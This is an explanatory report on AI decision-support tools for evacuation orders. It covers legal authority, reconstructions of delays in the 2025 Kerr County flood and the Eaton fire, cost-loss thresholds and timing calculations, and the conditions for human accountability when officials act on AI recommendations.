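# AI decision-support tools for evacuation orders: speed, decision quality and human accountability

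## Who orders an evacuation, and what does an AI decision-support tool do?

An evacuation order is an official instruction to leave an area now because a flood, wildfire or storm threatens the people in it. In the United States, a local official such as a mayor, the elected head of a county or a sheriff usually issues it. These officials rely on forecasts that may turn out wrong, and they often have only hours or minutes to decide. Software companies now sell them AI decision-support tools, which use machine learning or a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to forecast, summarise, simulate or recommend while a person makes the decision. When researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, surveyed the market for AI products for disaster work, they expected to find perhaps dozens but found 1,179, as two of them recounted in RAND's *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026).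 Only some of those products bear on evacuation.

### The steps of an evacuation

Take an invented but ordinary case: heavy rain at night over a small river in rural Texas.

1. Detection. At 1:00 a.m. a gauge upstream records a sudden rise.
2. Forecast. At 1:30 the National Weather Service, the federal forecaster, issues a flood warning: water will reach the riverside streets at about 5:00.
3. Notice. The county's emergency manager, the official who prepares for disasters and advises on protective orders, sees the warning and telephones the county judge. In Texas a county judge is the elected head of county government.
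4. Decision. The county judge orders an evacuation, or waits.
5. Area. Somebody draws the line between the streets that must empty and the streets that can stay.
6. Alert. Somebody writes the message, and somebody with access to the alert system sends it.
7. Departure. Residents read the message, look out of the window, ring a neighbour, pack and drive away.

Emergency planners use the term "milling" for people looking around and phoning others before they act. The State of California's *Statewide Alert and Warning Guidelines* (2024) lists reducing milling as one purpose of an evacuation order.

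The time the county has for steps 3 to 6 is the lead time minus the clearance time. Lead time runs from the warning to the arrival of the hazard, which is three and a half hours in this case. Clearance time is how long it takes to move everyone out once they have been told to go. If clearance takes two hours, the county has an hour and a half, or thirty minutes if the emergency manager sleeps through the first hour. If clearance takes four hours, no order issued after the flood warning can get everybody out in time, and the county judge would have had to act earlier on weaker evidence. A better forecast lengthens the lead time, and quicker office work uses less of it. Clearance time depends on roads, vehicles and how many people leave at once, so a smaller area usually empties sooner.

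Ordering an evacuation earlier raises the risk of a false alarm, which is an order for a flood that never arrives. In a false alarm, families lose a night's sleep or a day's wages, some crash on wet roads, and some may ignore the next order. A missed event is a flood that arrives when no order has gone out. At 1:30 the county judge can reduce the risk of a false alarm by waiting for another gauge reading, but every minute of waiting raises the risk of a missed event, or of an order so late that people are caught on a flooding road.

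A flood warning is a forecaster's statement about the river, whereas an evacuation warning is an instruction from local officials, one step below an order. *California Standard Statewide Evacuation Terminology* (2024), from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), defines an evacuation order as "a lawful order to leave now", issued when there is an immediate threat to life. An evacuation warning means there is a potential threat, so most residents should get ready to leave, but people who need extra time, and people with pets or livestock, should leave at that point.

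### Who may give the order

State law settles who holds the power, and the states differ a good deal.

In Texas the governor can only recommend an evacuation. Under the Texas Government Code a county judge or a mayor may order one, and if the two disagree the county judge's decision prevails. Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3111* (2005) created this local power. A later provision, Texas Government Code's *Mandatory Evacuation* (2026), lets the same officials compel people who stay behind to leave, and authorise reasonable force to remove them. The code also makes the county judge or mayor the area's "emergency management director", with the emergency management coordinator as the director's assistant.

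In Florida, the power starts with the governor, who may "direct and compel" an evacuation. The Florida Attorney General has described an executive order that passed this power to local governments for cases where the governor had not acted. In Oregon, a city or county that has declared an emergency may authorise an agency or an official to order people out, according to Oregon Revised Statutes' *ORS 401.309* (2017).

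California gives the power to order an evacuation to the widest range of officials. Cal OES's *Legal Guidelines for Flood Evacuation* (1997) lists the governor, the governing body of a county or city (or whomever that body authorises), and certain law enforcement officers. The guidelines base the sheriff's power partly on an inference: the penal code lets officers close a disaster area to the public, so they can also evacuate it. CDC's *California Mass Evacuation Laws* explains that the same section of the code covers designated employees of the state forestry and fire department.

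This route is quick because one officer can close an area by word of mouth, but according to the guidelines, instructions may vary from officer to officer. The guidelines instead recommend a formal order under a declared local emergency. They suggest that the governing body adopt a standby order in advance, stating who may act for it and under what conditions, so that it does not have to meet during the emergency.

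Wildfires involve another official, the fire incident commander, who directs the firefighting. *Emergency Evacuation Terminology*, a guide for residents from the City of Roseville, California, includes fire departments among the bodies that may initiate an evacuation order. In practice, the incident commander usually judges which neighbourhoods lie in the fire's path, and sheriff's deputies get people out. This arrangement works if both agencies agree on who decides, but the consultancy McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which examined Los Angeles County's response to the January 2025 fires, found the county's policies on who decides "unclear and contradictory".

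In France, the mayor directs the response to a disaster in the commune, the smallest unit of local government. If the disaster grows beyond the commune, the prefect takes over. The central government appoints one prefect to represent it in each département. In Texas, by contrast, when a flood crosses a county line, the two elected county judges decide separately, each for their own county.

A law can also name the right person but leave no one in charge when that person is away or asleep. After the Central Texas floods of July 4, 2025, state legislators filed a bill that would have set lines of succession for county judges and mayors and licensed local emergency coordinators, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The bill died that September when the state Senate finished its business without taking up the House's version, as The Texas Tribune's *Bill overhauling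 disaster emergency response misses final approval in Texas Senate* (2025) reported.

### Advising, deciding, sending

The person who understands the forecast seldom has the authority to sign the evacuation order. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, surveyed local emergency management agencies between August 2024 and March 2025 for its *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025). The chief emergency manager was also the jurisdiction's chief executive in only 2% of agencies, and reported directly to that executive in 72%. One manager described the job as "responsibility for everything and authority over nothing". Some places shorten the chain of command during a declared emergency, so that a coordinator who normally answers to the fire chief answers to the city manager instead.

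Sending an alert requires separate authority from ordering an evacuation. Under the State of California guidelines, a local government must obtain authority to use the federal system that carries alerts to phones and broadcasters, and must set up a chain of command for starting, correcting and cancelling them. The guidelines also list four questions for the sender to answer first, including whether the threat is imminent and whether other channels would be too slow. A single "no" is a reason to reconsider. The alert can therefore still wait on someone else's judgement after a county judge has decided to evacuate.

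Small places have the opposite problem, because one person does nearly everything. In a survey by Argonne, 57% of local agencies had one or fewer permanent full-time employees, and 22% had none. Among jurisdictions with under 50,000 people, 73% had one or fewer full-time staff, compared with 2% of those with more than 500,000. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a report for Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, cites the survey's findings as a main reason for the interest in AI.

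Staffing is probably somewhat worse than Argonne's survey suggests, because small jurisdictions replied about half as often as large ones. Only 1,689 of the 7,164 agencies contacted replied. Existing staff also don't spend all their time on disasters. In Saluda County, South Carolina, ProPublica found a team of six whose duties included the county's IT and a spay and neuter programme. Large agencies can be understaffed too, as McChrystal Group judged the Los Angeles County emergency office to be with 37 employees.

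### What the tools hand the official

Greenberg and Anderson's report draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. The emergency managers among them most often named working out what was going on as their main difficulty. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," said a county official. Participants suggested 40 uses for AI, and prediction to support decisions drew the most interest. They were a small group with an interest in the subject, so the ranking shows what such people want but is little evidence of what works.

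Products in this market go by many names. For an evacuation, the useful way to sort them is by what they show the official.

| Output | Example in the river case | What the official still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A 60% chance that water reaches the riverside streets by 5:00 | Whether 60% is enough to order people out |
| Summary | One page drawn from gauges, emergency calls and road reports | Whether it omits or garbles something that matters |
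| Simulation | Two hours to empty the area, or three if the bridge floods | Whether residents will behave as the model assumes |
| Recommendation | Evacuate the riverside streets now | Whether to accept the advice or override it |
| Drafted message | Alert text in English and Spanish | Whether every street, route and time is right |

The biggest change comes when a tool goes from forecasting to recommending. A forecast that flooding is 60% likely leaves open how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed flood. A recommendation already assumes an answer, because somebody chose the threshold at which the tool switches from "wait" to "go". That may have been the county, in a plan it adopted beforehand, or an engineer at the software vendor. An official who can't find out who set the threshold and what it is can only guess when to override the tool's recommendation.

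An official can question a probability, but cannot easily notice that a summary has left out a phone call about a blocked road. Greenberg and Anderson heard this worry from emergency managers whose organisations had not approved a language model. The managers suspected that staff were using one anyway, and feared that less experienced staff would miss its errors and base recommendations on them.

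One product may cover several rows of the table. RAND's researchers describe a possible wildfire tool that would combine fire spread, weather, traffic and camera data to flag a changing evacuation problem, which involves both forecasting and summarizing. More often, they found products that each cover one narrow part of the problem and leave the buyer to connect them, which is a lot of work for an agency with one employee. Access was also uneven when Argonne surveyed local agencies. It found that 49% had access to some kind of decision-support software, whether for evacuations or for managing volunteers, and 23% had access to AI. Those numbers are old, and RAND's researchers say emergency managers have since begun to experiment widely.

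None of these tools acts alone, meaning that a person can stop their output before it reaches the public or closes a road. Earthquake early warning systems do act alone, because shaking follows within seconds and nobody has time to approve each alert. Floods, hurricanes and most wildfires leave at least a few minutes for approval. One city in the Aspen Digital workshops is building dispatch software that sends notifications automatically once a human has approved them. This is decision support as long as the person reviews the messages. If a duty officer approves forty messages without reading them, the software is effectively acting alone, even if the manual requires human approval.

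### What accountability requires

Greenberg and Anderson state the principle that public officials "retain accountability for decisions based on AI outputs". This identifies who should be blamed, but it does not show that the official was in a position to decide anything. A fuller definition of accountability requires that a named person had the authority and a real chance to decide, can give reasons for the decision, and can face consequences for it.

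The first part requires more than a title. Suppose the Texas county judge receives a recommendation at 2:55, with the alert already drafted and a note that it must go out by 3:00 for people to leave before the roads flood. The judge has the legal authority, but whether they have a real chance to decide depends on what they can see in five minutes, whether anyone is available to question, and whether saying no is a practical option. The coordinator is in the opposite position, having studied the river for hours but lacking the power to order an evacuation.

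The reasons have to be the official's own, meaning that the official can explain them to a resident or an inquiry. "The software recommended it" is only part of an explanation. The official also needs to say why it made sense to rely on that software for that river on that night. Consequences need not come from a court. A mayor can lose an election, a sheriff can face a public inquiry, and a coordinator can lose a job. None of these can happen to a program. The company behind it might lose a contract, but it never had the power to order an evacuation.

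The test does not depend on whether the decision turns out to be right. A county judge who orders people out on a sound forecast, explains why, and answers for the order at the next public meeting has met all three parts, even if the river does not flood.

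## Where does the time go before an evacuation order reaches the public?

An evacuation order can reach the public late for four reasons: officials have no data on the hazard, nobody can reach the person who decides, that person has not decided, or the message goes out slowly. A faster forecast helps only with the first. Two disasters in 2025 have records detailed enough to time most of these delays: the flood in Kerr County, Texas, on July 4, and the Eaton fire in Los Angeles County on the night of January 7. Investigators reconstructed these nights because they went badly, so the delays in the records may not be typical.

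### Kerr County, July 4, 2025

A flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, 37 of them children. The river runs east through the county. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, is on the South Fork, about five miles upstream of the community of Hunt. The city of Kerrville is about 9.5 miles downstream of Hunt. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) reconstructs the night of the flood from alert records, call logs and river gauges. Because the review examined the forecasters and not the county, it has much more detail on what the forecasters did.

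The first notice came the day before, when the Weather Service's Austin/San Antonio office issued a flood watch, meaning that flooding was possible, at 1:18 p.m. on July 3. At 7:58 p.m. it extended the watch to the next morning. Neither message triggered phone alerts. The office also emailed situation reports at 2:22 p.m. and 8:32 p.m. to about 1,970 contacts, including Kerr County. This information was too little to justify evacuating the riverside, but it was enough for a county to decide who would stay awake overnight.

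| Time, July 4 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 a.m. | Flash flood warning for an area including Hunt, with phone alert |
| 2:45 | Another emailed situation report |
| About 3:00 | River reaches flood stage at Hunt |
| 3:33 | River flood warning for Kerrville, with no phone alert |
| 3:35 | Forecasters extend the flash flood warning, with phone alert |
| 3:38 to 3:43 | Forecasters ring the county's emergency management coordinator twice and the sheriff's office three times, without success |
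| 4:03 | Flash flood emergency for the Hunt area, with phone alert |
| 4:22 | A firefighter asks dispatchers for a county phone alert |
| 4:32 | Forecasters get through to the sheriff's office |
| 5:10 | Hunt gauge records 37.52 feet, its last reading |
| 5:34 | Flash flood emergency from Hunt through Kerrville, with phone alert |
| About 6:00 | River reaches flood stage at Kerrville |
| 6:19 | Forecasters get through to the coordinator |

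The Weather Service estimated a lead time of 106 minutes between the 1:14 a.m. warning and flood stage at Hunt, longer than its goal of 65 minutes. But the phone message only called the situation life-threatening and advised people not to travel unless they were "fleeing an area subject to flooding or under an evacuation order". It did not tell anyone to leave. The longer text behind the 3:35 a.m. alert included an instruction to move to higher ground, but the short version shown on phones omitted it, as did the short versions at 4:03 and 5:34.

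The forecasters first telephoned Kerr County at 3:38 a.m., 144 minutes after the flash flood warning and about 38 minutes after the river passed flood stage at Hunt. The coordinator did not pick up, and calls to the sheriff's office disconnected immediately. When a forecaster got through at 4:32, the sheriff's staff said that low-water crossings were flooding and that they were getting too many calls to talk for long. At 4:42 the forecasters left the coordinator a voicemail about the flash flood emergency. They reached the coordinator at 6:19 and by then were describing a 34-foot crest at Kerrville. The Weather Service also runs a chat system for its partners, but not all county officials had an account.

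These failed calls also left the forecasters with less information. The South Fork had no river gauge upstream of Hunt, so no instrument was measuring the water near Camp Mystic. Forecasters had radar and rain gauges, which show how much rain is falling but not how high the river is. They were calling the sheriff's office partly to ask what people could see. Without those reports, they declared the 4:03 a.m. emergency from the rain data alone.

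Even the gauge at Hunt reported the river's level late. It sent readings every 15 minutes, and they took another six or seven minutes to arrive, so the newest figure on a forecaster's screen could be up to 22 minutes old. Between about 3:00 and 5:10 a.m. the river at Hunt rose from roughly 10 feet to 37.5, or about a foot every five minutes. At that rate, the river could be more than four feet higher than the latest reading. A better model using the same readings would have been missing the same information about the South Fork. The Weather Service isn't responsible for funding or installing gauges.

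Camp Mystic lost time even though the 1:14 a.m. phone alert covered the camp and the people who could order campers out of their cabins were on site. The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) concluded that the camp had no written emergency plans that met state requirements, and that it did not evacuate in time "despite ample opportunity to do so". Staff moved girls from some cabins in several trips, while other cabins evacuated themselves. The committees left legal responsibility to the civil courts. An extra half-hour of warning does little for a site in this position unless someone has decided beforehand what staff must do when a warning arrives.

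#### Kerrville's missing two hours

The first phone alert to cover Kerrville, a flash flood emergency at 5:34 a.m., came only 26 minutes before the river there reached flood stage. The forecast was not the main reason for the short lead time, because the Weather Service had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville 121 minutes earlier, at 3:33. The Weather Service does not configure river flood warnings to set off phones, weather radios or the emergency broadcast system. People see them only on social media or if they have signed up for them, which is a poor way to reach anyone at that hour.

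Kerrville did not necessarily have a clear case for evacuation at 3:33 a.m., because the first river warning forecast moderate flooding, which may reach the lowest homes and roads along a river. Forecasters raised the forecast to major flooding at 4:46 a.m. An official who waited for that forecast before ordering an evacuation would still have had 74 minutes before the river reached flood stage, nearly three times as long as the phone alert gave.

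The Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, objected to judging a single flood against the 65-minute goal, which it described as an average over all flash flood warnings. It said the local office had averaged 99 minutes over 43 flash flood events between July 2 and 6. The inspectors replied that an average would hide differences between communities, and they were right for this purpose. Kerrville residents had 26 minutes, and Hunt's longer lead time did not help them. Any AI forecasting tool that a vendor advertises by its average lead time will raise the same problem.

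#### The wait for a county alert

Kerr County could send its own messages through CodeRED, a commercial service that calls and texts people on its contact list. According to press reports of the dispatch recording, a firefighter asked at 4:22 a.m. whether dispatchers could send a CodeRED alert telling people around Hunt to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor would have to approve it.

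Press accounts differ on how long approval and sending took. Some put the first message about an hour after the request and others about 90 minutes after, while some residents said theirs came after 10 a.m. These accounts can all be true, since the shorter figures are for the first messages anyone received and the 10 a.m. reports are from particular households. The most sensible estimate seems to be 60 to 90 minutes, which would put the first message between about 5:20 and 5:50 a.m. This estimate is weaker than the other figures for that night because the inspectors did not time this exchange.

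Even at its shortest, the wait was long for a message of one or two sentences. The firefighter had already said what the alert should contain. A language model that drafted the text in five seconds would have saved almost no time, because the dispatcher was waiting for permission to send it. The county could have removed this delay by authorizing the dispatcher on duty to send a message telling people to move to higher ground when a firefighter at the river asked for one.

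### The Eaton fire, January 7 and 8, 2025

The Eaton fire started at about 6:15 p.m. in a canyon above Altadena, a Los Angeles County community with no city government. The Palisades fire had been burning on the other side of the county since that morning. Lake Avenue, which runs north to south through Altadena, was a boundary between the county's evacuation zones. Zones east of it received evacuation orders that evening, but zones west of it did not receive theirs until 3:25 a.m., when homes there were already burning. FireRescue1 reported that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths were in west Altadena.

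Two consulting firms have since examined the delay. McChrystal Group's *Timeline Overview of Eaton Fire* gives the main times. Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) reconstructs the night in more detail from dispatch logs, phone records and satellite images. Los Angeles County hired Citygate at the request of its fire department, whose decisions were in question, so the report's times deserve more trust than its conclusions.

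| Time, January 7–8 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground the aircraft |
| 7:26 | First evacuation orders, for seven zones |
| 9:00 | Orders for two more zones immediately east of Lake Avenue |
| 11:49 | A fire chief reports a building on fire west of the avenue |
| 12:55 a.m. | A sheriff's unit reports a house on fire west of the avenue |
| 1:07 | Satellite image shows intense fire on the ridge, heading for Rubio Canyon |
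| 1:34 | Satellite image shows fire spreading down into the canyon |
| 2:18 | Radio report that the fire is moving west along the foothills |
| About 3:00 | Incident command directs the county's emergency office to send new orders |
| 3:25 | Evacuation order for 13 zones, including west Altadena |
| 5:13 | Main fire front has crossed to the west side of the avenue |

#### What the commanders could see

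Commanders normally learn from aircraft where a wildfire is going, but wind grounded the aircraft from 6:45 p.m. until 9:01 the next morning. At 12:56 a.m., the chief running field operations could see perhaps 50 to 75 yards through the smoke, and the fire front was on a ridge about 1,200 feet higher up.

According to Citygate Associates, fire-spread software would not have filled the gap. The models then in use simulated fire in vegetation, not in streets of houses, and an analyst had to correct them periodically with observations of the real fire, which nobody could supply. These limits would have seriously restricted what a faster simulation could do that night, although other models may not share them.

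Satellites did record the fire's approach. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, uses satellite images to map the hottest parts of a fire about every 15 to 45 minutes. Its images from 1:07 and 1:34 a.m. show the fire coming over the ridge and down into Rubio Canyon, which opens towards Altadena. The consultants had these images when they wrote their report, but the commanders did not have them that night. If the 1:34 image had reached the command post immediately, it would have given the commanders 44 minutes more than the 2:18 radio report did, and the 1:07 image would have given them 71 minutes more. Delivery takes some time, so both figures are upper limits.

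The commanders also had plenty of reports from the ground. The building on fire at 11:49 p.m. and the house on fire at 12:55 a.m., the first that damage inspectors later confirmed, were both west of Lake Avenue. From about 1:00 a.m., sheriff's deputies were evacuating people west of the avenue who had received no order. Citygate Associates concludes that the commanders could not reasonably have called for orders there before 2:18 a.m., because scattered house fires did not show that the main front was coming. Falling power lines had probably started many of them, and similar fires to the east had not turned into a firestorm.

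This argument is fair for an evacuation order but weaker for an evacuation warning. California defines a warning as requiring only a potential threat to life. A confirmed house fire on the far side of the avenue and a fire at an unknown location in the canyons above surely met that standard. The county could have sent a warning at about 1:00 a.m. and waited for stronger evidence before issuing an order.

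Nobody put the reports together, partly because everyone who might have done so was busy. Between about 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews were handling some 30 building fires, an average of one new address every two minutes. Around midnight, a security supervisor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre west of the fire, had arrived at the command post to warn of a catastrophe if certain buildings at the laboratory caught fire. This took up much of the commanders' attention for about two hours. The consultants recommend that on such nights a specialist with no other duties watch the incoming information and advise the commanders. Software that plotted every reported fire on a map could help that person a good deal, and might help commanders consider the reports together even if the county had nobody to spare.

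#### From the radio report to the alert

At 2:18 a.m. someone above Lake Avenue radioed that the fire was moving west. According to the narrative that Los Angeles County published from McChrystal Group's review, the report came from fire department staff. According to Citygate Associates, it came from sheriff's deputies, but both accounts give the same time. A fire chief at the command post heard the radio traffic and immediately saw that more areas had to be evacuated.

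The chief then worked out the zones with a representative of the county's emergency office who was stationed at the command post. At about 3:00, the representative passed the list to colleagues in the county's emergency operations center, who prepared the alert in the county's software and sent it at 3:25. The alert went out 67 minutes after the radio report. Choosing and relaying the zones took about 42 of those minutes, and preparing and sending the alert took about 25.

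The records give only the start and end of the 42 minutes. The chief had apparently not hesitated over whether to evacuate, so most of the time must have gone on how far the area should stretch, on the relay, or on other emergencies. An exchange from earlier that night suggests how hard it was to keep track. At 11:30 p.m. the operations chief texted the incident commander two zones in the neighbouring city of Sierra Madre to add to the orders. The commander replied that they were in the queue. In fact the order for both had gone out at 11:08. The emergency office's representative was keeping the list on a paper pad and texting photographs of it. (Field staff also recall suggesting orders across the Altadena foothills shortly before midnight, which commanders do not recall, and the dispute led to an amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation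 Policies* (2026).)

FOX 11 Los Angeles' *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* reported the review's finding that sending a notification took 20 to 30 minutes. The 3:25 order fits that range, since it went out about 25 minutes after the command post gave its direction. According to Citygate's tables, the evacuation warnings in the same batch, for six zones in La Cañada Flintridge, went out at 3:36, or 36 minutes after the direction. The range is therefore best read as typical for that night, not as a maximum.

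The staff who sent the alerts were new to the software. The county had signed an expanded contract with Genasys for it in November 2024, and only four staff members had been trained on it when the fires began, according to OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). Less knowledgeable people were also filling key positions. By McChrystal Group's count, the county issued 158 evacuation notifications for the Eaton fire and 51 for the Palisades fire. Volume alone does not explain the 25 minutes, because the emergency office received no direction to send any evacuation message for the Eaton fire between 1:12 and 3:00 a.m., so the west Altadena order was not waiting behind other messages for that fire.

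The delay caused by unclear authority is harder to measure. McChrystal Group named gaps in decision authority as one of the main causes of the night's difficulties. The logs contain no dispute between agencies over who should order west Altadena to evacuate. Confusion over authority may instead have kept people from acting between midnight and 2:18. A deputy or fire captain who saw houses burning might have wanted a warning issued but been unsure whom to ask. The recorded times cannot confirm this.

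### How many minutes could each remedy have saved?

The table lists the intervals that can be worked out from the records. The minutes shown for each interval are the most that anyone could have saved by eliminating it.

| Interval | Minutes | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Kerr County: first call to the sheriff's office answered (3:40 to 4:32 a.m.) | 52 | No one reachable |
| Kerr County: first call to the coordinator answered (3:38 to 6:19) | 161 | No one reachable |
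| Kerr County: firefighter's request to first CodeRED message (from 4:22) | About 60 to 90 | No decision, then sending |
| Kerrville: river forecast to phone alert (3:33 to 5:34) | 121 | Slow sending |
| West Altadena: first confirmed house fire to radio report (12:55 to 2:18 a.m.) | 83 | No data on the fire front, and no one free to piece reports together |
| West Altadena: radio report to direction to send (2:18 to about 3:00) | 42 | Slow decision on the area, and relay |
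| West Altadena: direction to alert (about 3:00 to 3:25) | 25 | Slow sending |

A faster forecast would have helped least at Hunt, where phone alerts went off 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage. Fresher gauge readings could have let forecasters follow the river's rise up to 22 minutes sooner, and a gauge on the South Fork might have gained them more time. At Kerrville, the best imaginable forecast would have come with the first warning at 1:14 a.m., 139 minutes before the Weather Service issued its river warning. But a river flood warning would still not have reached phones. In west Altadena, faster delivery of the satellite images could have saved 44 to 71 minutes, while a faster fire model would probably have saved none.

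In Kerr County, a faster decision depended on someone answering the telephone. A coordinator who answered at 3:38 a.m. would have had 142 minutes to wake the county judge, choose which streets to evacuate and send an order before the river reached flood stage at Kerrville. Forecasters reached the coordinator at 6:19, 19 minutes after the river had passed flood stage there. For Hunt, even 3:38 would have been late. In west Altadena, choosing zones faster could have saved at most 42 minutes.

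Faster sending could have saved up to 121 minutes at Kerrville and up to 25 in west Altadena. A more realistic estimate allows some time for both choosing zones and sending the alert. If the Los Angeles commanders had taken ten minutes to settle the zones and the emergency office five to send the alert, the order for west Altadena would have gone out at 2:33 a.m., 52 minutes sooner.

The delays in the Kerr County rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. While the forecasters were calling the coordinator, the river warning for Kerrville already existed but had not gone out on a channel that would wake people. The delays in the west Altadena rows happened one after another, so eliminating all three would have brought the order forward by 150 minutes, to the time of the first confirmed house fire.

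These figures do not measure how many lives faster orders would have saved. An official who answered the telephone at 3:38 might have decided to wait for a stronger forecast, and residents who received an order might have stayed. At Hunt, an order after 3:00 a.m. could have sent drivers towards low-water crossings that were flooding. Some people also need far longer than others to leave. The main fire front crossed Lake Avenue about 108 minutes after the 3:25 order, which is ample time for a family with a car. But deputies and firefighters took several hours to empty a retirement community two blocks west of the avenue, because they had to carry residents with limited mobility down flights of stairs.

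The largest time saving available in Altadena needed no new technology. Nicchitta (2026) told Los Angeles County's supervisors in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* that the county's fire department now places neighbouring zones under an evacuation warning whenever it orders a zone to leave. In January 2025 the department did this only case by case. If the rule had applied on the night of the fire, the zones just west of Lake Avenue would have received a warning at 9:00 p.m., when the zones just east of it were ordered to leave. The warning would have come 385 minutes before their own evacuation order, early enough for people who needed hours to leave to start before the fire reached them.

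## How likely must a flood be before an official should order people out?

An evacuation order can make sense at a 1% chance of flooding if the flood would kill people who stayed at home and they can leave safely and with little disruption. If the water would only wet a few floors, even a 60% chance may not be enough. The official also has to decide while people still have time to leave, when the forecast is usually less accurate than it will be an hour later.

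### The cost-loss rule

Forecasters and economists handle this sort of choice with the cost-loss rule. Call the probability of the flood p, the cost of evacuating C, and the loss that an evacuation would avert L. An evacuation costs C whether or not the river rises. Doing nothing costs L if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages out at p × L. Ordering people out is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when:

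p > C ÷ L

The riverside streets in Texas can again serve as an example, with invented round numbers. Six hundred people live there, and leaving costs each of them $250 in lost wages, fuel and lodging, so C is $150,000. A deep, fast flood would kill three people whom an order would have saved. If the county values each life at $10 million, L is $30 million. The threshold is then 0.5%, or one chance in 200.

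L covers only the losses that an order can prevent. It excludes damage to houses, because the flood will ruin them whether or not anyone is inside. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how deadly the water would be.

| Flood | Deaths an order would prevent | L | Order if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and fast | 3 | $30 million | 0.5% |
| Moderate | 0.1 (one death in ten such floods) | $1 million | 15% |
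| Shallow | 0.02 (one death in fifty such floods) | $200,000 | 75% |

If a forecast gives a 60% chance that water will reach the streets, a county judge should order people out in the first two cases but not in the third. The judge therefore needs to know how deep and fast the water will be, as well as whether it will reach the streets.

The rule is useful even when nobody can supply an exact probability. Hoss (2013) reports in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* that the National Weather Service sent local coordinators daily river forecasts with a single expected water level for each of the next four days. Those levels could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, especially for the later days. An official can't put a water level into the formula, but if the threshold is 0.5%, the official only has to judge whether the chance of a deadly flood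 is greater than one in 200. If the forecast crest is a foot below the houses and the forecast is often off by several feet, it clearly is.

Officials can also apply the rule to one area at a time. *Optimal Evacuation-Decisions* (Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2020) models a seaside town whose government can evacuate the coastal strip or the whole town. The government weighs the harm to people who stay in a flooded area, its own costs, and the burden on residents if the alarm is false. The strip floods more often than the rest of the town, so it makes sense to evacuate it on weaker evidence.

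### The latest safe moment to order

The cost-loss rule shows whether to order an evacuation, but an order also has to leave enough time for people to get out. The latest safe moment is:

Expected arrival − clearance time − time to alert people and for them to start moving − safety margin

In the Texas case, the water should reach the riverside streets at 5:00 a.m., and clearing them takes two hours. Suppose it takes 40 minutes to send the alert, wake people and get them into their cars, and the county wants a 20-minute margin in case the river rises early. The latest safe time to order the evacuation is then 2:00 a.m., only half an hour after the flood warning.

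The next table shows what happens if the county judge waits. It uses invented probabilities and a steady rate of departure once people start to leave.

| Order given | Probability of flooding on the latest forecast | Streets empty at | People still there at 5:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 a.m. | 30% | 4:40 | 0 |
| 2:20 | 40% | 5:00 | 0 |
| 2:50 | 60% | 5:30 | 150 |
| 3:20 | 90% | 6:00 | 300 |

Waiting from 2:00 to 2:20 uses up the margin, which costs nothing if the water arrives when expected. Waiting from 2:20 to 2:50 is much more expensive. If the flood is deep and fast, the delay loses a quarter of the order's benefit, or $7.5 million. There is a 40% chance of that flood, so waiting costs $3 million on average. The most that waiting could save is the $150,000 cost of a needless evacuation, and there is a 60% chance that the evacuation is needless, so the better forecast at 2:50 is worth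 at most $90,000 on average, far less than the cost of waiting for it. If the flood would be shallow, 40% is below the 75% threshold and the judge should wait.

"Arrival" has to mean the moment when leaving becomes unsafe, which may be well before water reaches the houses. If the only road out runs through a low-water crossing that floods at 4:15, the latest safe moment moves earlier, to 1:15 a.m., before the Weather Service has issued its warning. By the time the warning comes, a full evacuation by car is no longer safe, and the better instruction may be to walk to higher ground.

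For a hurricane, the same subtraction spans days. Suppose that winds strong enough to make driving dangerous will reach a coastal county at 8:00 p.m. on Thursday. Clearance takes 30 hours, alerting people and getting them moving takes four hours, and the county wants a six-hour margin. The latest safe time to order the evacuation is 40 hours before the winds arrive, at 4:00 a.m. on Wednesday. Few people would hear an order at that hour, so the official would probably have to give it on Tuesday evening. According to the State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made*, the main factors in choosing when to evacuate include travel in daylight and enough time for the news media to spread the word.

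The National Hurricane Center normally issues a full forecast every six hours, so waiting for one more would use up the whole margin. But a new forecast can save more money than in the river case, because hurricane evacuations are so large. In September 2018, as Hurricane Florence approached, South Carolina ordered 1 million people to leave from noon the following day. The Conversation reported that the number fell to 870,000 after updated forecasts moved the storm's probable path away from three southern counties. At $250 a person, 130,000 fewer evacuees would save $32.5 million. South Carolina got some of the benefit of waiting without giving up its margin, because it announced the order first and revised it later.

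### HURREVAC, the existing tool without AI

US officials already have software that does this subtraction for hurricanes. HURREVAC, short for "hurricane evacuation", is a free program from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and its partners. It times evacuations without machine learning, so it is a good baseline for judging AI tools.

FEMA's *Evacuation Decision Assistance Tool for Government Officials* (2007) describes a program that uses the National Hurricane Center's forecast to calculate when 39 mph winds would reach the county, adjusting the forecast for a direct hit or a worst case. The program looks up the clearance time for a storm of that strength, given how quickly residents are likely to respond and how many tourists are in town. It then subtracts the clearance time from the winds' arrival time to get an "evacuation decision time". FEMA tells officials to consider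 other factors too, such as the time of day.

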